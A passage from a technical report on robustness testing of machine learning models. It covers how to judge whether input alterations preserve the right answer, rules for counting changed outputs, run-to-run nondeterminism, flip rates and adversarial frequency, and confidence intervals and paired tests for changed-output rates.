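For p = 0.12 this comes to about 4%, so the 4% for room echo is compatible with each listener hearing a difference in about one in eight clips.

The study also leaves out several of the suite's alterations: music, babble, clipping, the phone line and spectral tilt. Music is the most worrying omission, because a sad tune under a neutral sentence might well affect the emotion people hear, and music at 20 dB is quiet but easily audible.

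Jaiswal and Mower Provost recommend changing the speed of a whole clip by no more than 5%. This limit is cautious, but they tested only changes of 25%, so their study doesn't show what share of clips would sound different at 5% or 10%.

They also tested an emotion model on the alterations that had barely changed listeners' judgements, and its accuracy fell sharply under background noise and echo. They could therefore attribute most of that fall to the model.

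### Reviewing failures by hand

Testers can have a panel of listeners check the alterations before the test, or they can run the test first and examine only the cases where the output changed. *ASTER* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the second approach for speech recognition systems used by people who stutter.

They needed artificial stuttering because existing recordings of people who stutter were too uniform and had no transcript of what the speaker had meant to say. ASTER, their tool, starts from fluent recordings, locates each word and syllable, and adds one of five kinds of stuttering:

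- A *block* puts 50 to 200 milliseconds of silence between two syllables of a word.
- A *prolongation* stretches a syllable to between two and four times its length.
- A *sound repetition* copies a syllable two to four times.
- A *word repetition* does the same with a whole word.
- An *interjection* inserts a filler such as "uh", taken from the same recording so that the voice matches.

The metamorphic relation is that the transcript should stay the same when the recording is altered. ASTER flags a case when the similarity between the altered recording's transcript and the original text is below 0.8, where 1 means identical. People then listen to the flagged cases. Liu and colleagues found that about 31% of them were false alarms at this threshold. The edits had garbled some recordings so badly that a human could not make out the words either.

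Without the review, a tester would have counted 100 failures for every 69 real ones, an overcount of about 45%. If ASTER flagged 20% of altered recordings, the failure rate after review would be just under 14%.

The remaining 69% depend on which transcript is considered right. Someone dictating a message wants "He plays for Pisa" even if she repeated the first word several times. A court reporter or a speech therapist may want every repetition written down. Liu and colleagues sorted 1,069 errors made by commercial systems and found that about 35% were repeated words or syllables that appeared in the transcript, as in "HeHeHe plays for Pisa". These are errors in dictation, but many of them would be correct in a verbatim transcript.

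ASTER also tries to discard garbled recordings automatically. It runs several speech recognisers on each altered file and prefers files on which they disagree, because if one recogniser fails where another succeeds, the words are probably still intelligible. It also prefers files whose text remains close to the original, and it drops a file only if another is better on both measures. This is useful but far from reliable, because recognisers can also disagree on a garbled file by guessing differently, and the 31% of false alarms suggests that they do.

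Liu and colleagues then tested whether the generated stuttering sounded real. They paired 40 generated clips with 40 real ones and asked participants from their university to pick the real clip in each pair. The 100 completed surveys showed almost no agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.063, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Liu and colleagues concluded that people could not tell the two apart.

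That is decent evidence of realism, though people who stutter or speech therapists might have done better. It is weaker evidence that the labels were preserved, because a clip can sound like genuine stuttering and still have lost a word. To check this, the researchers would have had to ask participants to write down what they heard.

### Automatic quality scores

Listening takes time, so testers sometimes use software that predicts how listeners would judge a recording. PESQ, a standard measure from telephony, estimates how people would rate the quality of an altered recording by comparing it with the original. STOI, a measure from research on noise reduction, estimates how much of the speech people would understand. A tester can set a minimum score and discard every altered file that scores below it.

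This works best for speech recognition, where the right answer stays the same as long as people can make out the words. The tester still has to choose the cut-off, ideally by having people transcribe some files that score near it. STOI also compares the two recordings moment by moment, so it cannot handle edits that stretch or cut the speech.

Audio quality scores can be misleading about whether an alteration has changed the emotion in a clip. A clip with loud rain gets a poor score, although Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that such noise rarely changes the emotion people hear. A pitch shift can leave the audio clear but change the perceived emotion in more than a fifth of clips. Testers of emotion models should use these scores only to remove damaged files, and rely on listeners to judge whether the emotion has changed.

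### How invalid cases distort the rate

Suppose a tester alters 1,000 recordings and, without her knowing, the alterations change the right answer for 50 of them. A model that always gives the right answer will change its output for only those 50. Its changed-output rate will be 5%, even though it made no mistakes.

A flawed model, by comparison, changes its output for only 30 of the 50, and also for 19 recordings whose right answer stayed the same.

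| | Perfect model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes among the 950 valid pairs | 0 | 19 |
| Changes among the 50 invalid pairs | 50 | 30 |
| Changed-output rate | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Unchanged rate | 95.0% | 95.1% |

The suite's small-changes tests require an unchanged rate above 95%. The flawed model would pass, and the perfect one would fail.

More generally, let v be the share of invalid pairs, a the share of valid pairs for which the output changes and b the same share for invalid pairs. The measured rate is

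r = (1 − v)a + vb.

The tester wants to know a but measures r. She usually doesn't know b, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so she can only conclude that a lies between (r − v)/(1 − v) and r/(1 − v), with 0 as the lower bound if the first value is negative. If v is 5% and the measured rate is 20%, a is between about 16% and 21%, and the invalid pairs hardly matter. With the same v and a measured rate of 4.9%, a could be anything from 0 to 5.2%. Invalid pairs therefore matter most in tests of small alterations, where good models have low rates, although small alterations are also the least likely to produce invalid pairs.

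Jaiswal's dissertation shows the effect on a real model. Her algorithm adds alterations to a clip one after another until the model's label changes. With five attempts per clip and any alteration allowed, it changed the activation label of 29% of clips for one of her models. When she restricted it to alterations that listeners mostly ignored, the figure was 18%. Some of the 11-point gap must be label changes that a listener would have agreed with. The rest may be real errors, since even lowering the pitch left the perceived emotion the same in about 70% of clips.

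To estimate v, a tester can have people compare the original and altered versions of a random sample of recordings before she runs any model. She can reuse that sample for every model she tests with the same alteration. Reviewing only the changed outputs, as Liu and colleagues did, takes less listening when changes are rare. For the flawed model above, reviewers would listen to 49 pairs instead of 1,000 and would remove the 30 false alarms. But they would miss the 20 recordings for which the right answer changed and the model's output did not.

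## Deciding whether an output has changed

Once a tester is confident that an alteration preserves the right answer, she needs a rule for when two outputs count as different. The share of outputs counted as changed can be many times higher under one rule than under another. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) gave a small language model the same 3,380 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming several times without altering anything. Between two runs, an average of 24.56% of outputs differed in their text, but only 3.01% differed in their final answer and 1.38% in their grade (right or wrong).

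### Class labels

A classifier's output usually counts as unchanged only if both versions of the input get the same most probable label. audEERING uses this rule in the speech emotion suite. Nothing else in the output affects the result, as two invented recordings show. The probabilities are for anger, neutral, happiness and sadness, in that order.

| Recording | Original | Altered | Top label |
|---|---|---|---|
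| A | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.10, 0.10 | unchanged |
| B | 0.41, 0.40, 0.10, 0.09 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.10, 0.09 | changed |

The rule misses the change in recording A, where the classifier went from near certainty to a near tie, but counts a full change for recording B, where only a hundredth of the probability moved. Whether that is a fault depends on how the output is used. If a call centre's software acts on the label alone, the change in B alters what the software does. If it acts only when the classifier gives a label a probability of at least 90%, the change in A affects it and the change in B does not.

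Very small disturbances produce only changes like B. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) shows this for a language model, which in effect classifies at every step by choosing the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from a long list. The paper compares the model's top choice when it processes a text alone with its top choice when it processes the same text alongside 31 others, which slightly alters the rounding. The top choice changed in 62 of 32,640 steps, and all 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart. A changed-label rate therefore depends partly on how many of the test inputs are close calls.

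CheckList's extra condition, that the probability must also move by more than 0.1, would remove B from the count but still miss A. To catch A, the tester can add up the absolute changes in all the probabilities and halve the sum, which gives the share of probability that moved from one label to another. This share is 0.55 for A and 0.01 for B. She then has to decide how large a share counts as a change, and she needs the probabilities, which some commercial services don't return.

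### Numerical scores

The suite's models for arousal, dominance and valence output a score between 0 and 1. audEERING counts a score as unchanged if

|f(T(x)) − f(x)| < 0.05.

An output counts as changed if it moves by at least 0.05. A move from 0.48 to 0.54 is therefore a change, but a move from 0.48 to 0.52 is not.

The rate can depend heavily on this tolerance. Suppose an alteration shifts a model's scores by random amounts that follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.025.

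| Tolerance | Changed-output rate | Result at a 95% pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | fail |
| 0.03 | 23% | fail |
| 0.04 | 11% | fail |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | pass |
| 0.06 | 1.6% | pass |
| 0.10 | under 0.01% | pass |

The model is the same in every row. Testers should plot the rate against the tolerance or publish the differences themselves, because the rate at a tolerance of 0.05 alone doesn't show how close the differences were to 0.05.

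The right tolerance depends on how the scores are used. Another of the suite's tests treats an arousal score of 0.55 or more as high. A move from 0.53 to 0.56 counts as unchanged even though it crosses that threshold, and a move from 0.60 to 0.90 counts as a change even though both scores are high. Even the move from 0.48 to 0.52 would trigger an alert in software that raises one at 0.5.

The rule also doesn't account for the direction of changes. If an alteration raised every score by 0.04, the unchanged rate would be 100%, yet the model would rate every speaker as more aroused. By comparison, the suite's fairness test for language allows a difference of only 0.03 between the average score for one language and the average for all languages. A robustness test should report the average shift along with the unchanged rate.

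A fixed tolerance also favours models with a narrow range of scores. If a developer moved all the scores in the example halfway towards 0.5, the shifts would halve and the changed-output rate at a tolerance of 0.05 would fall from 4.6% to almost nothing, even though the model would be no more robust. To compare models fairly, a tester can divide each difference by the standard deviation of that model's scores on the original recordings.

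### Transcripts

The strictest rule for a speech recogniser is to count any difference between its transcripts of the original and altered audio as a change. This rule is easy to apply and misses nothing, but it treats "OK" and "okay" as different. Testers usually convert both transcripts to lower case and remove punctuation before comparing them. Numbers, contractions and variant spellings need separate rules.

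*Word error rate* allows for degrees of difference. Software aligns the two transcripts and counts the words it would have to substitute (S), delete (D) or insert (I) to turn one into the other. With N words in the transcript of the original recording,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Engineers normally use this formula to compare a transcript with a correct one typed by a person. Here it compares the same recogniser's transcripts of the original and altered recordings, so it measures how much they differ, and the transcript of the altered recording may be the better one. The tester counts a transcript as changed if the result exceeds a tolerance, such as 20%.

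A third rule compares meaning. A separate model turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of several hundred numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. The tester picks a cut-off and calls anything below it a change.

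These rules give different results for both invented pairs in the next table. The embedding column shows the likely result, since the actual result depends on the embedding model and the cut-off.

| Original and altered transcript | Exact match | Word error rate, 20% tolerance | Embedding similarity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I will call you at five thirty" / "I'll call you at 5:30" | changed | changed (57%) | probably unchanged | same |
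| "Do not send the report to Anna" / "Do send the report to Anna" | changed | unchanged (14%) | probably unchanged | opposite |

Comparing embeddings works well for the first pair but is risky for the second, because its sentences share nearly all their words and many embedding models give too little weight to "not".

In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used several of these measures on the smallest version of Whisper. Their software searches for synthetic speech that sounds natural but produces a wrong transcript, so its 98% success rate does not measure how often Whisper fails on ordinary recordings. The measures can diverge widely. The average difference in characters was only 0.047, while the average distance between embeddings was 0.439. In one example, "hikes" became "Heiks" and "season" became "Caesar", which changes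 few letters but ruins the sentence.

They also removed function words such as "the", reduced the remaining content words to their base form, and counted how many survived. In that example, two of the four survive, "grand" and "road". This method ignores harmless differences in small words, but many standard lists of function words include "not", and with such a list the rule would find no change in the message about Anna.

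The tester also has to decide whether to count changed transcripts or average the word error rate. If there are ten transcripts of ten words each and one word changes in every transcript, the average word error rate is 10%, but the changed-output rate under exact matching is 100%. If all ten changed words are in the same transcript, both rates are 10%. For dictation, where someone has to correct every faulty message, the count of changed transcripts is probably more useful.

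### Free text from language models

A language model can word the same answer in many ways, so exact matching mostly detects differences in wording. One solution is to compare only the final answers. The tester instructs the model to reply with yes or no, or to put its result on a last line in a fixed format, and a short program extracts it. The program must also treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number.

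Extraction works well for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It fails if the model doesn't follow the format or reaches its length limit before giving an answer, and the tester may then count a formatting error as a changed answer. It also misses changes in the reasoning. Comparing grades instead of answers misses even more changes, because a model that switches from one wrong answer to another keeps the same grade. This is one reason fewer grades than answers changed in Rane's runs.

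Longer answers, such as medical advice, have no single value to extract. Embedding similarity can show that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" mean the same (an example from Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*). But two long answers on the same subject can have similar embeddings even if they recommend different doses. The similarity cut-off for counting an answer as changed is also hard to choose, because a value that suits one-line answers may not suit whole paragraphs.

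The tester can instead use a second language model to judge whether two answers agree. Such a judge can handle negation and detect a changed dose, but it also makes mistakes. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a collection of text alterations from IBM, used Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether altered texts kept their meaning. As a check, Tran included edits that deliberately changed the content, and the judge still labelled about 15% of those pairs as the same. It also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". This looks like a mistake, although Tran prints only the beginning of the rewrite. Tran's judge compared inputs, but a tester can check a judge of outputs in the same way, by including pairs for which the correct verdict is already known.

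Tran also found a moderate correlation of 0.57 between the judge's verdicts and embedding similarity. The two are therefore not interchangeable, and a tester should have people read some of the pairs on which the methods disagree.

Errors in altering the inputs and errors in comparing the outputs add up. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 metamorphic relations. The average failure rate was 18%. They checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real. If that share held for all the failures, the true rate would be closer to 11%. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the tool they built, reports that the share of false alarms ranges from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Testers therefore can't use the 60% figure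 to correct their own failure rates and have to inspect failures from their own tests.

### Running the same input twice

Some models give different outputs for identical inputs. A tester who runs each original and altered input only once will attribute these differences to the alteration. She therefore needs a control in which she runs the original inputs twice and compares the outputs using the same rule.

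Suppose 4% of outputs differ between two runs on identical inputs, and 9% differ between the original and altered inputs. Only the excess of 5 percentage points is evidence that the model is sensitive to the alteration. The tester can't tell which individual changes make up the excess, so no single change is proof of a fault.

Much of the variation in language models' outputs is deliberate. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the draws repeatable, but chance still affects the comparison. The altered input changes the probabilities, so the same random number may select a different token, and another seed might have given a different result.

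With *greedy decoding* (temperature 0), the software always takes the most likely token. Speech recognisers often work this way. OpenAI's code for Whisper starts at temperature 0 by default but retries at higher temperatures if the transcript looks repetitive or improbable, so the transcript of a difficult recording can still vary between runs. Testers can switch off these retries. If the alteration has random settings, as the suite's gain test does, they should also save the altered files so that every model receives the same ones.

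Greedy decoding still leaves some variation, because computers round after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server that processes requests in batches may add numbers in a different order depending on which other requests are in the batch. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

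A small chance of change at each step adds up over a long answer. The 62 changes in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* are 0.19% of steps. If changes at that rate were independent, an answer of 300 tokens would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one.

Rane used greedy decoding and a fixed seed for the runs described at the start of this section, yet restarting the program changed almost a quarter of the texts. When the same questions also arrived in a different order, 29.00% of texts and 1.72% of grades changed. Rane then switched to *batch-invariant kernels*, routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Every text was then identical in every run, and the model ran about 4% slower. This is the cleanest control available, but only people who run the model on their own hardware can use it. The evidence for it here comes from one researcher's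 tests of one model with 4 billion parameters.

One repeat may not be enough for a reliable baseline. The number of grades that differed between any two of Rane's three restarts ranged from 25 to 62. An unchanged set-up looked significantly worse than the baseline when the baseline was only the pair with the fewest differences. Rane recommends at least three runs of the unaltered inputs, including some in a different order.

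Repeat runs can differ much more than this. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026), language models labelled pieces of software code three times with the same prompts. Depending on the model and the prompt, between 0% and 25% of labels differed between two repetitions. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), language models operated a desktop computer and attempted each task three times. Between 11.8% and 20.4% of tasks (12.4% for GPT-5) failed completely in at least one attempt and succeeded at least partly in another, although the starting screens differed slightly because clocks and notifications had changed. Cho and colleagues, however, concluded that random variation was not a major concern in their tests. Testers therefore need to measure it for their own model and task.

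### Sampling each input many times

If a model is meant to run with random sampling, a test with greedy decoding measures its behavior under a setting that users won't encounter. The tester can instead run the model many times on each version of the input and compare how often each answer appears.

Suppose a model answers yes to a question 90% of the time, and 55% of the time after the question is reworded. If the model runs once on each version, the two answers differ with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.55, or 46%. Two runs on the original differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, so the rewording raises the chance of a different answer by 28 percentage points.

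Subtracting the original's repeat rate can fail, however. If the model answers yes 50% of the time before the rewording and 90% after it, one run of each version differs half the time, but so do two runs of the original. The excess is zero despite a large shift. The tester can fix this by repeating the altered input as well and subtracting the average of the two repeat rates. Two runs of the altered version differ 18% of the time, so the average is 34% and the excess is 16 points. For a question with two possible answers, this excess always equals

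(p − q)²,

where p and q are the probabilities of a yes before and after the alteration. It is zero only if they are equal.

Rauba and colleagues extend repeated sampling to free text. Their method samples a set of answers to the original prompt and another set to the altered prompt. It computes embedding similarities among the original answers, and between the original and altered answers, then measures how far these two sets of similarities differ. To see whether chance could explain the difference, it shuffles all the answers into two random groups many times and repeats the calculation. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the alteration probably had an effect.

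The method doesn't require known correct answers or access to the model's internals. But it requires sampling many answers per prompt, and it detects only differences that show up in the embeddings. Its baseline is only the answers to the original prompt, so it would have trouble with a case like the one above, where those answers are evenly split. With enough samples, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters as much as its significance.

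### What typos and rewording do to language models

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, altered 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions, then gave the original and altered versions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. They made typos by swapping neighbouring letters and rewrote the questions by hand. The outputs were easy to compare because the prompts limited the models to a few fixed answers. The table shows how often the outputs changed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

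| Task | Alteration | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of messages | typos | 16% | 14% |
| Questions | typos | 14% | 28% |
| Questions | rewording | 14% | 18% |
| Questions with background facts | typos | 6% | 8% |
| Questions with background facts | rewording | 4% | 8% |

In one case Gemini switched from yes to no when "sclerosis" became "scleorsis". Both models changed fewer answers when the prompt supplied the relevant facts, perhaps because they had less to guess. But each question is worth 2 percentage points, so the smaller gaps in the table could easily be due to chance. Racharak and colleagues also don't report how often answers changed when the same question was repeated unaltered. In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, GPT-4o's labels varied between repetitions, so some of the changed answers here may have nothing to do with the typos.

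*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of rewording, with 13 models and 2,781 questions from four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, then had GPT-4.1-mini and a second model check that the meaning was the same. People reviewed about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used deterministic decoding to avoid random sampling.

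They compared the result for the original wording with the most common result across all the wordings. The two differed for up to 23% of questions. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the study, they differed for 21.8% of questions on SimpleQA, which contains short factual questions, and 12.7% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. Paraphrases that changed the question might account for a few per cent. Rounding effects like those in Rane's runs might add another one or two per cent, if they are similar in these models. Most of the changes would still be unexplained.

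The comparison rule also matters for SimpleQA, which grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 was correct on only 9.1% of the original questions, and its most common result was "correct" for only 6.8%. The result changed on 21.8% of questions, and changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9 points of that. In the remaining cases, at least 5.9% of all questions, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

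Faghih and colleagues also report that up to 47% of question sets contained at least two different results. That figure isn't comparable to a rate from single pairs, because each extra paraphrase gives the result another chance to change. If each of five paraphrases had an independent 10% chance of changing the result, 41% of sets would contain a change.

*Code Roulette* (2025) compares the effect of an alteration with the model's ordinary variation. Four language models wrote programs at temperature 0 from prompts with typos, synonyms or paraphrases. When the unaltered prompt was repeated, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini wrote programs with a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, while the programs from Llama 3.3 and Claude 3 Haiku varied more. Heavy typos lowered the similarity to about 0.3 for most models, but they also made the prompts almost unreadable. Synonyms and paraphrases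 had a much weaker effect.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers. Researchers gave 42 models 30 prompts and four paraphrases of each, and collected 20 responses to every version. Embedding similarity was only 0.04 higher for responses to the same prompt than for responses to its paraphrases. Rewording therefore added little variation that embeddings can detect beyond what already existed among responses to the same prompt.

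## From individual changes to a rate, an error margin and a verdict

When each input has one altered copy, the changed-output rate is the number of changed outputs divided by the number of inputs. With several copies per input, the tester has to decide which outputs to compare and whether to count pairs or inputs. She also has to allow for chance, because a different sample of inputs would have given a different rate.

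### Sequences of altered images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-P, a test that uses many copies of each input. It takes the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and turns each one into sequences of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of sequence, and in most of them each frame slightly alters the one before, for example by sliding the picture one pixel to the left or making it a little brighter.

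The *flip probability* is the share of steps at which the model's label changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

flip probability = (number of frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / (m(n − 1)).

For noise sequences, Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare every later frame with the clean first frame, because each noisy frame is a new alteration of the clean photograph and has no particular relation to the frame before it.

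The two comparisons can give very different results for the same labels, as two invented sequences of 31 frames show.

| Labels in the sequence | Changes from the previous frame | Changes from the first frame |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" 16 times, then "dog" 15 times | 3.3% | 50% |
| "cat" and "dog" in turn | 100% | 50% |

Comparing the outputs for neighbouring frames measures flicker, which matters for video. To measure how often the output differs from the one for the unaltered input, each output is compared with that of the first frame. The speech emotion suite does this for most of its alterations.

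Some alterations change every model's outputs more often than others do. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each flip probability by that of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They call the result the *flip rate*, and its average over the ten alterations the mean flip rate. The name can be confusing because many people use "flip rate" for the plain changed-output rate. ResNet-50, a newer network, had a mean flip rate of 58%, so it flipped a little over half as often as AlexNet. Its labels changed at only about 8% of steps on average.

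Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability also hides how much more often some alterations change outputs than others. ResNet-50's flip rates for Gaussian noise and brightness were nearly the same, at 59% and 62%. But AlexNet's flip probabilities were 23.65% and 4.89%, so ResNet-50 changed its label for about 14% of the noisy frames and only 3% of the brightness steps. Multiplying a model's flip rate by AlexNet's flip probability gives how often the model's outputs changed.

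Hendrycks and Dietterich single out the result for ResNet-18, a smaller related model, on sequences that gradually change the size of the picture. Its label changed at 15.6% of steps, or between four and five times over 30 steps on average, even though neighbouring frames look almost identical.

These figures describe networks that are now old. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested later ones on ImageNet-P in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, again with AlexNet as the baseline. Their figure for one older network, DenseNet-161, agrees with the 2019 figure of 46.9%, so the two sets of results seem to be on the same scale. A more accurate version of ResNet-50 scored 48.1%, and BEiTv2-L, a large network pre-trained on a bigger set of images, scored 14.5%. Wang and colleagues also tested the networks on three other collections of altered images,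 two of them newer than ImageNet-P, but on those they measured accuracy instead of counting changed outputs.

### One random alteration or the worst one

Hendrycks and Dietterich average over alterations that they chose without looking at any model. A stricter test searches for the alteration that does the most damage to the model at hand. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined a rate of this stricter kind. For an input x, let ρ(x) be the distance to the nearest altered input that gets a different label. They measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel. The *adversarial frequency* is then the probability, for a randomly chosen input, that this distance is within a limit ε:

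φ(ε) = P[ρ(x) ≤ ε].

An input counts as a failure if any alteration within the limit, ε, changes the label the model gives it, even if that alteration is unlikely to occur by accident. Bastani and colleagues set ε at 20 for pixel values that run from 0 to 255.

The definition is exact, but nobody can try every possible alteration, so testers have to search. A search can miss label changes that exist, so the estimates are lower bounds and depend heavily on the search method. For LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, an existing method found label changes for 1.32% of images, and the new method of Bastani and colleagues found them for 7.15%. A faster method, which takes a single step in a promising direction, found one in 10,000 images.

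A low estimate can also mean that the developer has trained the model against the search method used to produce it. Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet on the altered images found with the older method. The frequency then fell from 1.32% to 0.99% when measured with the older method, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the new one.

Bastani and colleagues also measure *adversarial severity*, the average of ρ(x) over the inputs that fail. Smaller values are worse because they mean smaller alterations are enough to cause a failure. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) describes a version that averages over all inputs and so needs no limit on alteration size. A tester could do something similar with gain by turning each recording down in steps of 1 dB and noting where the output first changes. She would learn more from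 the average than from the rate at −2 dB alone.

Derington and colleagues say they based the speech emotion suite's percentage of unchanged predictions on adversarial frequency. The suite's test is much milder, because it tries only one randomly drawn setting per file and does not search for a worse one. This suits their aim of testing for disturbances that occur in ordinary use. They leave out deliberate attacks because they assume people will use these models only where the risk is low or absent.

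The gap between the two kinds of rate can be large even without an attacker. Suppose a tester makes ten altered copies of each recording, and each copy has an independent 5% chance of changing the output. The changed-output rate over all pairs is 5%, but the share of recordings with at least one change is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

The changes may not be independent of each other. The suite's small-changes group has ten alterations, and a model can pass all of them with almost 5% of outputs changing each time. The share of recordings that change under at least one of these barely audible alterations could then be anywhere from about 5%, if the same recordings change every time, to about 50%, if no recording changes more than once. To find the true share, the tester has to keep the results for each recording instead of averaging them for each alteration.

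For a short list of settings, such as the four in the gain test, she can compute the worst case exactly by running every recording at every setting. The random rate better indicates how often users will notice a problem if each recording reaches the model once, under one set of conditions. The worst-case rate matters more if someone can keep trying until the output changes.

### The error margin

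If the output changes for 12 of 300 recordings, the changed-output rate is 4.0%. This is only a rough estimate of the rate for all the recordings the model might receive. Testers usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

For rates close to zero, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With n recordings, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are

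(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 12 changes in 300, the 95% confidence interval for the change rate is about 2.3% to 6.9%, so the interval for the unchanged rate is about 93.1% to 97.7%. If the pass threshold is 95%, the measured unchanged rate of 96.0% is a pass, but the interval includes rates below 95%, so it remains uncertain whether the model meets the requirement.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no changes, because it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval for 0 changes in 300 runs from 0% to 1.3%. For the report's opening example, in which the output changed for two of ten recordings, it runs from 6% to 51%.

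The next table shows how many recordings it takes to settle the matter when the observed rate is 4%.

| Recordings | Changes | 95% interval | Verdict at a 95% pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.6% to 9.8% | undecided |
| 300 | 12 | 2.3% to 6.9% | undecided |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0% to 5.4% | undecided |
| 5,000 | 200 | 3.5% to 4.6% | pass |

The whole interval drops below 5% at around 1,800 recordings. A model with an observed rate of 1% needs far fewer because its rate is further from the threshold. Since the test requires no labels, more recordings are often easy to get, and a tester with an undecided result should usually run more.

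### Recordings that are not independent

The formula assumes that each recording is an independent draw, like a coin toss. Speech collections rarely meet this assumption because they contain many recordings of each speaker. If one woman's ordinary voice lies close to the model's boundary between neutral and sadness, a small alteration will change the model's output for many of her recordings. Thirty recordings of her then provide much more information about her than about other people. Recordings made in the same room or with the same microphone cause a similar problem.

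The tester can allow for this by resampling speakers, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. List the speakers in the test set.
2. Draw the same number of speakers at random from the list, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the recordings of each drawn speaker, as many times as that speaker came up, and compute the changed-output rate.
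4. Repeat this several thousand times and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the rates. The remaining range is the interval.

Suppose the 300 recordings come from ten speakers with 30 each, and that one speaker accounts for nine of the 12 changes while three others have one each. About 35% of the resampled sets leave out the speaker with nine changes, and about 7% include her three or more times. The resulting interval is roughly 0.3% to 10%, much wider than the Wilson interval of 2.3% to 6.9%. The extra width reflects real uncertainty, because ten speakers are too few to show how common voices like hers are.

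Several altered copies of one recording aren't independent either. Ten copies of each of 300 recordings make 3,000 pairs, but a recording whose output changes under one kind of noise will often change under another. The extra copies reduce the chance variation from the random settings, but they add no new speakers. Resampling deals with this too, as long as it keeps all of a speaker's recordings and their copies together.

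The method needs a reasonable number of speakers. The suite's small-changes tests for arousal use two datasets. One is IEMOCAP, and the test portion that Derington and colleagues use comes from two recording sessions with one man and one woman each. Four speakers allow only 35 different resampled sets, too few for a trustworthy interval. The other dataset, a set of podcast recordings, has 60 speakers and is much better suited. Derington and colleagues compare each rate directly with its threshold, without an interval, so a verdict based on four speakers and a narrow margin should count for little.

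### Comparing two models

Suppose the first model changes its output for 12 of the 300 recordings and a rival changes its output for 24. Their intervals, 2.3% to 6.9% and 5.4% to 11.6%, overlap, but using that overlap to judge whether the difference could be luck ignores the fact that both models were given the same recordings. A hard recording tends to change both models' outputs, so it doesn't help show which model is better.

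McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the recordings on which the models differ. If the models are equally robust, each of these recordings is as likely to count against one model as the other, so the tester can calculate the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one she sees. With totals of 12 and 24, the result depends on how many recordings are counted in both.

| Both changed | Only the first model changed | Only the rival changed | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
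|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 6.5% |

The first row is fairly strong evidence that the first model is more robust, and the second row is weak evidence. Someone who knows only the two rates can't tell the cases apart.

McNemar's test again assumes that the recordings are independent. When they come from only a few speakers, the tester can resample speakers as before and compute the difference between the two models' rates each time. If nearly all the differences have the same sign, the ranking is probably sound. Eleven models make 55 pairs, so a few pairs will appear to differ at the usual 5% level even if all the models are equally robust.

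### Agreement by chance

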